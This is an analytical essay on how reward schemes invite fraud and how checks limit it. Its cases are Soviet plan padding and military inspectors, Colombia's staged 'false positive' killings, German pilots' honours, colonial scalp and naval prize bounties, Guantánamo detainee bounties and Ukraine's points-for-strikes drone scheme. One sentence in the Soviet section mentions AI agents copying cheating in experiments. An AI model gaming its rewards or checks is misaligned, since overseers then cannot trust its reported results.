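The party files contain fewer than 100 proven cases of fraud from twenty years. Fraud may have been rare, or investigators may have found very little of it. Most émigrés said that small falsifications were common and large ones were dangerous. One former ministry official said that serious people did not falsify reports because "Everyone is checking up all the time." The large frauds in the archives do not prove him wrong, because investigators probably chose the most serious complaints.

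Harrison tried to estimate how much fraud went unrecorded. He started from a review of surveys of scientists, in which 2% admitted inventing data and 34% admitted lesser misconduct, a ratio of 1 to 17. If the same ratio applied to Soviet managers, and the authorities recorded a third of major frauds, they would have recorded only about one minor fraud in a thousand. This is a guess at the order of magnitude, since scientists answering an anonymous survey may have little in common with factory directors under Stalin.

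The files also give a distorted view of how common each method was. Only five cases involved hidden reserves, and all five were discovered because the manager had broken other rules and an insider reported him. Hiding reserves may have been the most common method and the least often detected.

Detected cases are also an unreliable measure of how fraud changed over time. The number of party cases peaked during the war, again near the end of Stalin's rule, and most sharply in 1960. The commission admitted that it had neglected warnings about farm fraud in the late 1950s. Harrison thinks that fraud itself rose, and suggests that managers copied one another, as AI agents have copied cheating in recent experiments. He argues that a crackdown would have brought in more small offenders, whereas the average loss rose with the number of cases. But the average loss could also have risen if a busy commission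 investigated only the worst complaints.

These waves matter to economists who use Soviet statistics. Nove had proposed a law of "equal cheating", which held that managers exaggerated by about the same proportion every year. Reported output would then always be too high, but its growth rate would be roughly right. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, concludes that cheating varied too much for this to hold from one year to the next. He still thinks fraud had little effect on long-run growth rates, partly because a factory that counted next month's output early had less to report the next month.

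### Inspectors who could refuse weapons

From 1930, the Soviet defence ministry stationed its own inspectors in weapons factories rather than rely on the factories' reports. The system was called *voenpriemka*, or military acceptance. In *Voenpriemka*, Harrison and Simonov (2000) count 20,281 inspectors in 1940 and guess that a typical factory had 30 to 50. Inspectors could enter any part of a factory day or night, test its products and refuse to accept them. Refusals hurt the factory because it needed accepted goods to fulfil its plan.

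Every factory also had its own quality department, but it reported to the director. The head of the quality department at one arms factory said that managers settled 99% of disputes in favour of production. At another, the quality chief refused to approve defective goods without a written order. The director backed down but sacked him two months later.

Markevich and Harrison (2006), in *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly*, used ministry and party archives to compare checks by factories' own quality departments with those by military inspectors. In the first nine months of 1940, an ammunition factory made 6.6 million shell cases. Its quality department scrapped 2.74% of them, and the military inspector then scrapped a further 10.5%. At an aircraft factory, an inspector found up to 80 defects in aircraft that the quality department had passed. The military inspectors were clearly stricter,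 although these are individual examples. Party auditors sometimes accused inspectors of rejecting too much.

Factories could wear inspectors down by resubmitting the same goods. In early 1934, a gun factory in Tula made 3,000 carbines and presented them for acceptance 23,000 times, an average of almost eight times each. If an inspector had a 10% chance of passing a faulty carbine at each attempt, a carbine submitted eight times without repairs would have a 57% chance of being accepted. The total number of attempts doesn't show whether the factory repaired the carbines between inspections, as intended, or resubmitted them unchanged.

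The pressure to accept was strongest during the war. One tank factory's own history gives these figures:

| | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted tanks with no recorded defects | 7% | 14% | 29.4% | 49% |
| Average recorded defects per accepted tank | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Accepted tanks that inspectors had to retest | 36% | 13.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

Some of the improvement is probably real, because the factory had just been assembled from evacuated plants in 1942 and its workers gained experience. But inspectors who became more lenient would also have recorded fewer defects. In July 1943, inspectors across the industry eventually accepted 99% of tanks. In the summer of 1942, troops reported that one in ten new tanks from this factory reached the front needing repair, and the inspector there believed the troops reported only a quarter of the defects.

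Inspectors were most willing to compromise on delivery dates. Of all the padded reports the party commission uncovered in the defence industry, military inspectors had reported only two. In 1944, an inspector and a factory director signed a telegram reporting that the factory had fulfilled 101.5% of its April plan, although both knew the figure included part of May's output. An official in the defence ministry had approved such arrangements before. Inspectors could test a gun's quality, but they had less reason to insist on a delivery date when the gun would arrive a few weeks later anyway.

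Factories also tried to win inspectors over. In 1933, the security police found that factories were paying inspectors bonuses based on how much they accepted. The government banned such payments in 1934. In 1938, the defence minister also forbade inspectors to accept flats, furniture and cars from the factories. Markevich and Harrison found only one documented attempt at bribery, in 1936. They note that inspectors may have been honest, their superiors may have covered for them, or the relevant files may still be secret.

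They think inspectors compromised mainly because the army could not go without weapons and usually had no other supplier. They express this in a simple model. The army expects quality to improve by $\gamma$ each period and rejects a share of goods equal to $\beta$ times the gap between the quality it expects and the quality it gets. The factory improves quality by $\alpha$ for each unit of rejection. If $\underline q$ is the quality the factory would choose without inspections, the process settles at

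$$\text{rejection rate}=\beta\gamma,\qquad \text{quality}=\underline q+\alpha\beta\gamma$$

More demanding inspectors get better weapons but must keep rejecting more of them. If the factory's response is too strong, with $\alpha\beta$ above one half, quality swings up and down instead of settling. The model explains why rejections never stopped, but Markevich and Harrison did not estimate its parameters from data.

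Inspectors were less effective where they had less time or information. One inspector might cover four to six shoe factories, and at some of these up to half of the accepted boots were substandard. Arms factories hid their costs by calling them secret. In 1935, one sold the ministry an explosive or chemical agent for 123,900 rubles a tonne when it cost at most 70,000 to make.

Harrison and Simonov conclude that the system "worked, but not well". Soviet weapons had earned a good reputation by the end of the Second World War, but arms factories also had first choice of materials and skilled workers, so inspection alone does not explain this reputation. Mikhail Gorbachev later extended military-style inspection to civilian factories, where it was ineffective. Harrison and Simonov attribute this to the civilian factories' lack of the same privileges, which the government could not give to every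 factory at once.

### A bonus for honest forecasts

In 1971, the Soviet government introduced a bonus formula meant to stop managers understating what they could produce. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed it in 1976. The planners first set a base target $\bar y$ and a base bonus $\bar B$. The manager then announces his own target $\hat y$, and after production the factory receives a bonus that depends on actual output $y$:

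$$B=\begin{cases}\bar B+\beta(\hat y-\bar y)+\alpha(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y\ge\hat y\\[4pt] \bar B+\beta(\hat y-\bar y)-\gamma(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y<\hat y\end{cases}$$

The manager earns $\beta$ for each unit by which he raises the target and a smaller reward, $\alpha$, for each unit he produces above his own target. He loses a larger amount, $\gamma$, for each unit of shortfall. (These letters are unrelated to those in the inspection model.) Suppose $\alpha=1$, $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=3$, the base target is 100, the base bonus is zero, and the manager knows he can make 120.

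| Target he announces | Reward for raising the target | Adjustment after production | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 | +10 | 30 |
| 120 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 130 | 60 | −30 | 30 |

The manager earns the most by setting an honest target. Each unit he produces but leaves out of the target earns 1 instead of 2, while each unit he promises but cannot deliver earns 2 and incurs a penalty of 3. This works whenever $\alpha<\beta<\gamma$. Soviet rules required $\alpha$ to be at least 30% below $\beta$ and $\gamma$ at least 30% above it.

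If the manager is unsure what he can make, his best target is the one he will reach with probability

$$P(y\ge\hat y)=\frac{\gamma-\beta}{\gamma-\alpha}$$

With rates of 1, 2 and 3, this is one half, so he announces the middle of his range. Raising the shortfall penalty to 5 would make it three quarters, and he would choose a safer target. A manager who dislikes risk would choose an even safer one.

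The formula does not remove the ratchet effect. With a base target of 90 instead of 100, the same output of 120 would earn 60 points instead of 40, so the manager still wants planners to underestimate him when they set the base. The government tried to reduce this problem by fixing base targets and rates for five years at a time. Weitzman thought this would help but wanted to see how the scheme worked in practice. Grigoriadis states in lecture slides that the scheme failed because of the ratchet effect, but this is weak evidence without factory data.

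The formula also depends on planners knowing the true output. If the manager can make 120 but safely report 130, he should announce 130 and collect 60 points. The formula then rewards him for accurately predicting his own false report. A manager who honestly announces 120 may also be tempted to lie if late deliveries limit him to 110. An honest report earns him 10 points, but adding ten fictional units raises that to 40, because each unit he reports up to his target adds 3 points, whether or not the factory made it.

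## Statistical studies: Colombian killings and German fighter pilots

The Soviet files cover managers who cheated and got caught, so they reveal little about what makes cheating more likely. Economists have studied this by comparing people or places that faced the same reward under different conditions. They have done so for Colombian soldiers, some of whom murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas, and for German fighter pilots in the Second World War.

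### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose a government starts rewarding soldiers for killing guerrillas, and murders of civilians then rise from 2 to 4 a year in towns with strong courts and from 3 to 9 in towns with weak ones. The increase is 6 in the towns with weak courts and 2 in the others, a difference of 4 murders a year. Comparing increases instead of final totals accounts for the towns with weak courts having had more murders to begin with. Economists call this method *difference in differences*.

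Those 4 murders reflect a stronger response to the reward only if murders would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. Attributing that response to the courts also requires assuming that the towns did not differ in some other way that made soldiers respond more, such as distance from the nearest journalist. Because researchers can't observe what would have happened without the reward, they check whether the two groups followed similar paths before it began and whether the gap closed after it ended, and adjust for differences they can measure.

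### Rewards for dead guerrillas

*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to Colombia. Álvaro Uribe became president in August 2002 and stepped up the war against left-wing guerrillas. The army began rewarding killings in combat with leave, promotions, medals and training courses. One soldier told a United Nations investigator that a killing earned 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to "earn" time off before important holidays.

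A secret army directive added a schedule of payments in November 2005. In principle the money was for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some received it. It capped the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters, so a unit could claim any number of rewards for unknown men. Soldiers did not need a superior's approval before an operation, and they could justify a killing with intelligence produced afterwards.

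### Why checking the body did not work

Soldiers abducted civilians or lured them to remote places, shot them, and put weapons beside the bodies, so a checker who asked for a body and a weapon would have found both. According to one soldier, units got the weapons by keeping captured guns off the books or buying others illegally. The victims were usually people on the margins of society, such as petty criminals, the homeless and the mentally ill.

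The death was real, and the soldiers had faked only the victim's identity and the battle. Counting the bodies more carefully could not expose this, because the count was correct. To reject the claim, someone had to find out who the dead man was, how he got there and whether he had fought.

In some cases this would not have been difficult. In 2010 the Colombian magazine Semana published photographs of bodies that soldiers had arranged carelessly. One man's fingers were on the trigger of a gun that forensic tests showed nobody had fired. Another man's boots were on the wrong feet. This suggests that the soldiers expected little scrutiny, and with reason, since the UN investigator Philip Alston reported estimates that as many as 98.5% of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished.

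The official totals were also suspicious. According to them, the state had killed, captured or demobilised more than 50,000 guerrillas between 2002 and 2007, but estimates put the guerrillas' strength at about 15,000. New recruits could explain part of the difference.

### A model of courts as checkers

The local branch of the Attorney General's Office carried out the first investigation of a combat death and could pass a suspicious case to local judges. These officials were outside the military chain of command, so their careers did not depend on the army's count.

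Acemoglu and colleagues extended Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to include them. An officer can put effort into fighting guerrillas or into staging killings. Staged killings count towards the officer's results at a rate $\alpha$, which is near 0 where courts are effective and near 1 where they are useless. In the simplest case, where neither activity affects the cost of the other and nobody kills bystanders by accident, the officer chooses

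$$\text{fighting effort}=\frac{\pi s}{c_T},\qquad \text{staging effort}=\frac{\pi s\,\alpha}{c_F}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the reward, $\pi$ is how much the officer cares about it, and $c_T$ and $c_F$ measure how costly each kind of effort is. Doubling the reward doubles both kinds of effort. A court that halves $\alpha$ halves the staging and leaves the fighting unchanged.

The model therefore predicts that a stronger reward will increase murders most where courts are weak and where officers are most eager for promotion. In Colombia, officers in the same job had different promotion prospects. The army grew from about 160,000 to 430,000 soldiers during the decade and ran short of generals, so it gave some brigades to colonels. Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, and a colonel commanding a brigade could hope to earn it with good results.

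### What the Colombian data show

The researchers took their murder figures from CINEP, a Jesuit organisation that compiles press articles and reports from local sources, especially the clergy. Official figures would have been a poor choice because they depend partly on the courts under study. The data cover 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010.

| Average deaths per municipality per year | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 (rewards in force) | 2009–2010 |
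|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians murdered and reported as fighters | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Guerrillas and paramilitaries killed by the state | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

Murders rose more than ninefold while the number of real fighters killed fell by about a third. This alone doesn't show that the rewards were responsible, because much else changed after 2002. For example, peace talks had collapsed, and the guerrillas withdrew to more remote areas.

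To compare municipalities, the researchers estimated an equation that, leaving out some terms, has the form

$$\ln(1+y_{mt})=\beta_C\,(R_t\times C_{mt})+\beta_J\,(R_t\times J_m)+\delta_m+\gamma_t+\text{controls}$$

Here $y_{mt}$ is the number of incidents in municipality $m$ in year $t$, and $R_t$ is 1 in the reward years and 0 otherwise. $C_{mt}$ is the share of local brigades under colonels. $J_m$ is the share of complaints against public officials in 1995–1999 that concerned judicial staff, used as a measure of weak courts. The term $\delta_m$ accounts for lasting differences between municipalities, and $\gamma_t$ for whatever affected the whole country in a given year.

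The estimate for weak courts, $\beta_J$, is 0.159 with a standard error of 0.039, so it is clearly different from zero. The estimate for colonels, $\beta_C$, is 0.032 with a standard error of 0.016, which barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both gaps were absent in 2002, just before the rewards began, and again in 2009.

These numbers are hard to interpret directly, so the researchers calculated how many deaths their equation predicts under other conditions.

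| Imagined change | Murdered civilians (1,181 observed) | Fighters killed (8,373 observed) |
|---|---|---|
| Generals command every brigade | 72 fewer (−6.1%) | 165 fewer (−2.0%) |
| Every municipality has the lowest possible score for weak courts | 112 fewer (−9.5%) | 128 more (+1.5%) |

By these estimates, better checking would have reduced military effectiveness only slightly, but it would have prevented only about a tenth of the murders. The rewards themselves may have had a much larger effect, but the equation can't measure it because $\gamma_t$ absorbs any increase that all municipalities shared.

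The figures for fighters killed also help to rule out the possibility that soldiers only fought harder and passed off accidental victims as guerrillas. In that case, weak courts would have made hard fighting more rewarding, and deaths of real fighters should also have risen more where courts were weak. The researchers found no sign of this larger rise.

The 11th Brigade illustrates the difference between colonels and generals. Colonel Borja, who led a special unit of the brigade, confessed to 57 of the killings. He said the brigade's commander, also a colonel, set quotas because he wanted his brigade to lead the national ranking. General Jorge Arturo Salgado then took command, investigated the reported kills and dismissed Borja. Reported killings fell from 181 to 60 a year.

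### Security and the courts themselves

The rewards did not measurably improve security in the places where officers had most reason to pursue them. In municipalities with more colonels, guerrilla attacks did not become less common during the reward years relative to other municipalities, and one-sided attacks by government forces became slightly less common. The estimate for guerrilla attacks is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about three percentage points in the chance of an attack in a given year. Guerrilla attacks across the country fell by about two-thirds after 2002, but comparing municipalities can't show whether the rewards contributed.

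Officers had a reason to weaken courts that might expose them, and they sometimes corrupted or obstructed investigations. Consistent with this, where colonels commanded more brigades, the share of all complaints that concerned judicial staff rose by about 1.5 percentage points from a typical level of 7%. This evidence that officers undermined the courts is weaker than the evidence on murders, because the same municipalities had already diverged from the others in 2002, and the divergence disappeared only when the researchers removed outliers.

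### How far the comparison shows cause

Acemoglu and colleagues do not present their estimates as causal effects. The result for courts is fairly robust and hardly changes when each municipality can follow its own long-term trend, but the estimate for colonels shrinks by 30–50%. Without the adjustments for local characteristics, the colonel estimate is usually smaller and not statistically significant.

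Colonels led very few brigades in 2003 and 2004, so the comparison of ranks depends mostly on the later years. The data record where a person died but not which brigade was responsible. Only 13 of 158 commanders led a brigade both as a colonel and as a general, too few to compare the same man's behavior before and after promotion. The measure of weak courts is crude, since a high share of complaints about judges may partly reflect good conduct by other officials. Random errors in this measure would tend to make the estimated effect of courts too small.

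### Victims and prosecutions

Colombia's 2016 peace agreement created a court outside the army, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), which has investigated the killings. Its count of victims has grown as it has combined more records. In 2021 it reported 6,402 for the years 2002–2008. By April 2026 the count had reached 7,837, and El País' *JEP advierte que habría 21.000 casos adicionales de falsos positivos* (2026) reports the court's warning that there might be 21,000 more cases with unidentified victims. El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026) gives the latest total, from November 2026, as 7,961 victims between 1990 and 2016.

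That total comes from a list of named victims compiled from official and private databases, reports to the court and soldiers' statements. For a smaller number, the court has established when, where and how they died. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) puts this smaller number at 2,702 people, killed in 1,625 incidents between 2002 and 2008, with a peak of 856 deaths in 2007.

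Both figures are far above the 1,181 murders in Acemoglu and colleagues' data, even though those data cover 2000 to 2010. Missing cases do not necessarily bias a comparison between municipalities. If CINEP missed more cases where courts were weak, the true effect of weak courts was probably larger than the estimate.

The court offers sentences without prison to defendants who admit responsibility and tell the truth. Those who do not can be sentenced to up to 20 years in prison. This gives soldiers a reason to confess and perhaps to exaggerate the role of their superiors. But some confessions have led to physical evidence. After five former officers testified about killings around Dabeiba, in north-western Colombia, investigators recovered 77 bodies. Europa Press' *La JEP sentencia a cinco mandos del Ejército de Colombia* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the court sentenced the five to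 between five and six years of restorative work, such as rebuilding roads and clearing mines.

The court's appeals chamber had already upheld similar sanctions on 12 former members of the La Popa battalion for crimes against 135 victims, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP confirma sanciones propias impuestas a 12 exintegrantes del Batallón ‘La Popa’* (2026). In October 2026 a former commander of the same battalion received a harsher sentence of six years and three months in detention, according to the station's *JEP dicta sentencia contra excomandante del Batallón La Popa de Valledupar* (2026).

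In November 2026 the court also named ten retired generals among those most responsible for the spread of the killings from 2005 to 2008. It asked seven to acknowledge responsibility. The other three, including the former army chief Mario Montoya, had repeatedly said they would not, so the court sent their cases to its prosecution unit for adversarial proceedings. The court found that the army had in practice treated combat deaths as its main measure of success.

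These findings complicate the contrast between colonels and generals. Acemoglu and colleagues had cited a list of officers under investigation in 2014 that included no generals, though they conceded that senior officers might have escaped scrutiny. The court has now attributed a role to generals who held posts above the brigades, such as division commands. Among brigade commanders, colonels may still have responded more strongly than generals, but some of the pressure on the colonels came from generals.

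### Public honours for German fighter pilots

German fighter pilots competed for recognition under a stricter check. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2021) studied 5,081 daytime fighter pilots who claimed at least one victory between 1939 and 1945. The armed forces' daily bulletin, broadcast on the radio and printed in newspapers, rarely praised an individual by name. Only 60 fighter pilots received this honour, and they averaged 107 victories each by the end of the war.

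Simply comparing a squadron before and after such an honour would be misleading, because the honoured pilot's current comrades flew in the same weather against the same enemy, so their results would rise and fall with his anyway. The researchers therefore looked at former comrades who had moved to other squadrons. When the bulletin praised Franz Doerr in June 1944 for 12 victories in one day, for example, they examined the results of Walter Schuck, who had not flown with him for 20 months.

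In normal months, pilots who had such a former comrade at some point in the war scored 0.7 victories and died at a rate of 2.7%. In months when a former comrade was honoured, they scored 1.4 victories and died at a rate of more than 4.1%. Adjusted for month, front, squadron, aircraft type and the pilot's record, their risk of leaving the data was still about 75% higher. Leaving the data usually meant death, but it could also mean capture or severe wounds. Deaths are confirmed for 2,724 of the 4,109 pilots who left.

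When one pilot was honoured, the best of the others mostly responded by scoring more victories, while average pilots were more likely to die. An honour could therefore raise the total number of victories but also lead to the deaths of pilots who had little chance of matching the man honoured.

Honours may have coincided with unusually intense fighting. To test this, the researchers assigned imaginary honours to pilots with similar records whom the bulletin had not praised, and found no response among their former comrades. The response to real honours was stronger among former comrades from the same part of Germany as the honoured pilot. Coming from the same region made no difference among pilots who had not served with him, which suggests that personal rivalry mattered more than reputation at home.

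It is harder to judge whether the air force gained overall. The simple averages work out to about 26 victories for each pilot lost in normal months and up to 34 in months with an honour. But the researchers also found from pilots' flight logbooks that the risk of death rose per victory as well as per day of combat. By 1944 new German pilots had less than half the flying hours of new British and American ones, so an experienced pilot was hard to replace.

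### Could the extra victories be exaggerated?

The researchers counted only victories that the Luftwaffe had confirmed. Confirmation required a witness and, on German territory, often an inspection of the crash site. Heinz Knoke, for example, received credit for 33 victories but not for another 19 that he couldn't get confirmed. Ager and colleagues accept that some confirmed claims were wrong, but attribute this mostly to confusion in combat rather than dishonesty.

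The main comparison is between each pilot's results and his own results in other months, so a pilot who always exaggerated to the same degree would not distort it. Pilots who exaggerated *more* after a rival's honour would distort it, and the confirmed victories alone can't rule this out. However, the same pilots also flew more combat missions and died more often, so at least part of their response was real. Comparing their individual claims with Allied loss records would show how many of the extra victories were genuine.

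### Strong rewards under strong and weak checks

In both countries, people competing for status responded strongly. The Germans took more risks in real combat, and the Colombians, whose claims faced little independent investigation, also staged combat. The contrast fits the idea that a strong reward is safer with a strong check, but it is not a controlled comparison. Even if nobody had checked, staging the destruction of an enemy bomber would have been much harder than staging the death of a guerrilla. The rewards also differed, and the German study measured how pilots reacted to another man's honour rather than comparing pilots who could earn honours with pilots who could not.

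Even a perfect check on victories would not have protected the average pilots, because the score left out the risk they took. A pilot could raise his score without false claims by flying when he should have stayed on the ground.

The Colombian murders fell by 96% between the reward years and 2009–2010, after the press reported that soldiers had abducted and killed 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá. The government then changed the reward rules, dismissed senior officers and created a special unit to investigate the crimes. Deaths of real fighters fell by 79% over the same period, so less fighting may account for part of the decline in murders. Because the government made its changes almost together, the data can't show whether removing the reward would have been enough without the investigations, or vice versa.

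## Case reports: bounties from scalps to filmed drone strikes

Bounty schemes pay for a piece of proof, such as a scalp, a captured ship, a prisoner or a video. Colombian soldiers supplied a body with a weapon beside it. How well each scheme worked depended on what the proof failed to establish and on whether anyone with a reason to object could see the proof.

### Scalps

Colonial governments in North America paid for scalps because militia parties fought in forests where no official could follow them. In November 1755 Spencer Phips, the lieutenant governor of Massachusetts, declared the Penobscot people enemies and offered these prices:

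| | Brought to Boston alive | Scalp |
|---|---|---|
| Male over twelve | £50 | £40 |
| Female, or male under twelve | £25 | £20 |

Phips's proclamation called the scalp "evidence of their being killed". A scalp was fair evidence that someone had died, but an official could not tell from it which nation the person belonged to, and could only guess at the age and sex that set the bounty. A living captive would have settled most of these questions, but the extra £10 for a man brought in alive may not have made up for the trouble of guarding him on the way to Boston.

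Militia captain James Cargill had exposed the weakness that summer. His men killed about a dozen Penobscots near Owls Head, Maine, while the Penobscots were still at peace with the colony. The dead included Margaret Moxa, whom local settlers knew as a friend, and her baby. Their scalps looked like any others, but the killings came to light because people nearby knew the victims. The authorities jailed Cargill, but a jury acquitted him.

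Even a truthful claim could have little to do with defence. In 1697 a raiding party took Hannah Duston captive in Massachusetts. She and two other captives escaped after killing ten members of the family group that held them, including six children. The colony's bounty law had lapsed, but its legislature paid the three £50 for the scalps.

The Mexican state of Chihuahua had the same problem with the scalp hunters it hired in the 1840s. It came to suspect John Joel Glanton, an American gang leader, of selling it the scalps of peaceful Indians and of Mexicans, the people it was paying him to protect, and drove him out. Nobody can calculate how often such frauds succeeded, because payment records give the number of scalps but not whose they were.

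### Prize courts and head money

The British navy also paid its crews for results, but only after a court had examined each claim. From 1708 the Crown gave captors the whole value of the enemy merchant ships they took. The captain received up to three-eighths, and the ordinary crew divided a quarter.

To collect, the captors had to bring the ship into port with her papers and cargo intact. Officials asked members of the captured crew a standard list of questions, and the court published a notice inviting anyone with an interest in the ship or cargo to come forward. A neutral merchant could argue that the goods were his. If the judge agreed, he returned the goods, and he could make the captors pay damages if they had no good reason for the seizure. Either side could appeal to London.

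The court also heard claims from the crews of other warships that they had played a part in the capture. A crew could usually share in the prize if their ship was in sight when the enemy surrendered, since its presence might have persuaded the enemy to give up. This rule encouraged doubtful claims, but they could not inflate the total because a prize had only one value. Each additional claimant reduced what the others received, so the others had a reason to object. The nine pilots who claimed the same Dornier in 1940 had no such reason, because crediting one of them took nothing from the other eight.

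A judge's incentives can distort a court's rulings. Colonial prize judges earned part of their income from fees on the cases they heard, and in the 1790s American shipowners complained that judges in the West Indies condemned neutral ships too readily. A commission set up under the Jay Treaty of 1794 later awarded the owners more than $10 million.

The procedure established who had taken what, but not whether the capture had helped to win the war. Parliament tried to correct this with *head money*, a payment of £5 for every man aboard an enemy warship at the start of the fight. Members of the captured crew swore to the number. A ship with 700 men brought £3,500, plus the value of the damaged hull. In 1762 two British ships took the *Hermione*, a Spanish treasure ship that resisted little, and her cargo brought in about £519,000. Each captain received some £65,000.

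The economist Douglas Allen argued in *The British Navy Rules* (2002) that such prizes tempted captains away from blockades and battles, and that the navy held them to their duty with strict fighting rules, logs kept by several officers, and courts martial. The best-known complaint is about Admiral George Rodney, who captured the rich Dutch trading island of St Eustatius in February 1781 and stayed for about three months to deal with the plunder. His subordinate Samuel Hood complained that, to protect the loot, Rodney had moved Hood's squadron away from the best position for intercepting a French fleet. That fleet got through and later helped trap the British army at Yorktown. Rodney defended his decisions on military grounds, and the French might have got through anyway.

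Court hearings also protected only those who could attend them. An 1825 act offered £20 for each pirate killed or captured in a fight and £5 for each of the others aboard. After a British force destroyed a fleet of Borneo war boats in 1849, a court in Singapore awarded £20,700 for 500 men killed and 2,140 others. Critics in Parliament doubted that the dead had been pirates. No one appeared in court for the men from Borneo, whereas a shipowner would have contested the charge in an ordinary prize case. Parliament repealed the fixed bounty in 1850.

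### Prisoners in Afghanistan and Pakistan

After the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, American aircraft dropped leaflets offering money for members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. One promised "wealth and power beyond your dreams". The proof was now a living man who could say who he was, but the accusation against him often came from the people handing him over, some of whom were being paid. The Associated Press reported in 2005 that detainees had told military tribunals their captors received between $3,000 and $25,000 for each person.

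The most quoted figures come from *Report on Guantanamo Detainees* (2006) by Mark and Joshua Denbeaux, lawyers for two of the detainees at the American prison at Guantánamo Bay. They analysed 517 summaries of evidence released by the Pentagon and found that American forces had captured only 5% of the detainees, while Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, America's Afghan ally, had handed over 86%. These percentages are less certain than they look because many summaries did not name a captor.

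They also do not show how many men were sold for bounties. Pakistani troops arrested many people crossing the border from Afghanistan, and would have arrested some of them without a reward. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in his 2006 memoir that his country had handed 369 people to the United States and earned millions of dollars in bounties, but he did not say which prisoners the payments were for.

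The two lawyers also reported that the summaries alleged no hostile act by 55% of the detainees. Joseph Felter and Jarret Brachman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, reread 516 of the summaries for the Pentagon in 2007 and classified 73% of the men as a "demonstrated threat". The two teams disagreed about which allegations counted as serious. Neither could check whether an allegation was true, because both had only the government's record of it.

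In the 1991 Gulf War the American army held 1,196 hearings for prisoners whose status was in doubt, and decided that 886 of them (74%) were displaced civilians. In 2002 the government decided that prisoners from Afghanistan did not need such hearings. Tribunals at Guantánamo began only in 2004. They reviewed 558 men, who had no lawyers and could rarely obtain witnesses from abroad, and found that 38 (7%) were not enemy combatants. The two groups of prisoners differed too much for the gap between these rates to measure the tribunals' errors, but a hearing held years later and thousands of miles away was clearly a weaker check than one held near the place of capture.

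Independent judges were harder to satisfy. Pakistani villagers had handed over Huzaifa Parhat along with other Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people from western China. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw out the finding that he was an enemy combatant. The government had pointed out that the same assertions about his group appeared in several intelligence documents. The judges answered that repetition did not make the assertions true, since all the documents might rely on one source.

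### How Ukraine pays for filmed strikes

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched a bounty scheme in late 2024 called Army of Drones Bonus, soon known as ePoints. Units earn points for filmed strikes on Russian soldiers and equipment and exchange the points for more drones. Kabachynskyi, in *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model*, an article for a state-backed outlet, explains that Ukraine did not have enough drones for everyone and wanted more to go to the units that used them best.

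An attack drone films its own approach, but the picture cuts out when it explodes. A second drone therefore has to film the result, which fighter gun cameras in 1940 seldom captured. *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, states that each claim needs at least two videos. In one pair from April 2026, the first video shows a Russian soldier running with his hands above his head until the drone reaches him. The second, from a surveillance drone, zooms in on his motionless body.

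Soldiers upload the videos to DELTA, the armed forces' digital map of the battlefield. Reviewers in an office block in Kyiv then watch the footage and decide whether the target was destroyed or only hit, because the two earn different numbers of points. One reviewer told the BBC that artillery was the hardest target to judge because the Russians hide their guns so well (*Kill Russian soldiers, win points*). The Ministry of Defence's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026) lists the reviewing body as the Innovation Development Fund, which belongs to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, so the reviewers are outside the chain of command of the units they judge.

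Units spend their points in an online shop called Brave1 Market. They choose drones, ground robots or jamming equipment, the manufacturer delivers, and the Ministry of Defence pays. These orders come on top of what the army supplies centrally. The shop has grown quickly:

- By January 2026 units had ordered more than 8.5 billion hryvnias' worth of equipment with points, as hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026) reported.
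- By September the figure was 51.9 billion hryvnias, for more than 750,000 items, and over 400 units had taken part, according to h.ua's *Міноборони підтвердило затримки з оплатами виробникам за програмою «єБали»* (2026).
- In November Mukhina (2026), in *What do front-line units pick most*, put orders from the shop at more than $2 billion and delivery of items in stock at about eight days.

The ministry has had trouble paying for this growth. In September it confirmed that it was late paying manufacturers. An industry group said some were owed hundreds of millions of hryvnias. The ministry blamed a plan to refinance the scheme with European Union loans and upcoming changes to the points, and promised to pay for everything already delivered.

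Rewarding units with equipment limits what an individual can gain from a false claim. In *How the Gamification of the Battlefield Is Reshaping War*, Beehner and Poltorakov (2026) contrast the Ukrainian scheme with Russia's Rubicon drone organisation, where they think financial incentives tied to targets have damaged discipline. Poltorakov is a major in the Ukrainian forces, so he is not a neutral judge. However, equipment also makes the next reward easier to earn. A unit that scores well gets more drones, hits more targets and scores better again, so a growing gap between two units' scores does not prove a growing difference in skill.

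### Changing prices to steer targets

Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the scheme as digital minister and became defence minister in January 2026, told the BBC: "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." The values are now secret, but officials and soldiers have disclosed some.

| Target | Points reported in 2025 | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Russian soldier killed | 2, then 6 | 12 from autumn 2025 |
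| Russian soldier captured | Ten times the value of a kill | |
| Drone pilot killed | 25 | Twice an infantryman |
| Tank destroyed | 40, or 8 in another account | |
| Tank damaged | 20 | |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 | |

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drone units competition awards e-points for the most kills*, a column from a drone battalion's headquarters, puts a tank at 8 points, while officials told the BBC it was worth 40. The ministry may have cut the value between the two reports. A tank was worth twenty soldiers under the oldest point values but fewer than four after the change in autumn 2025, even if it still earned 40 points.

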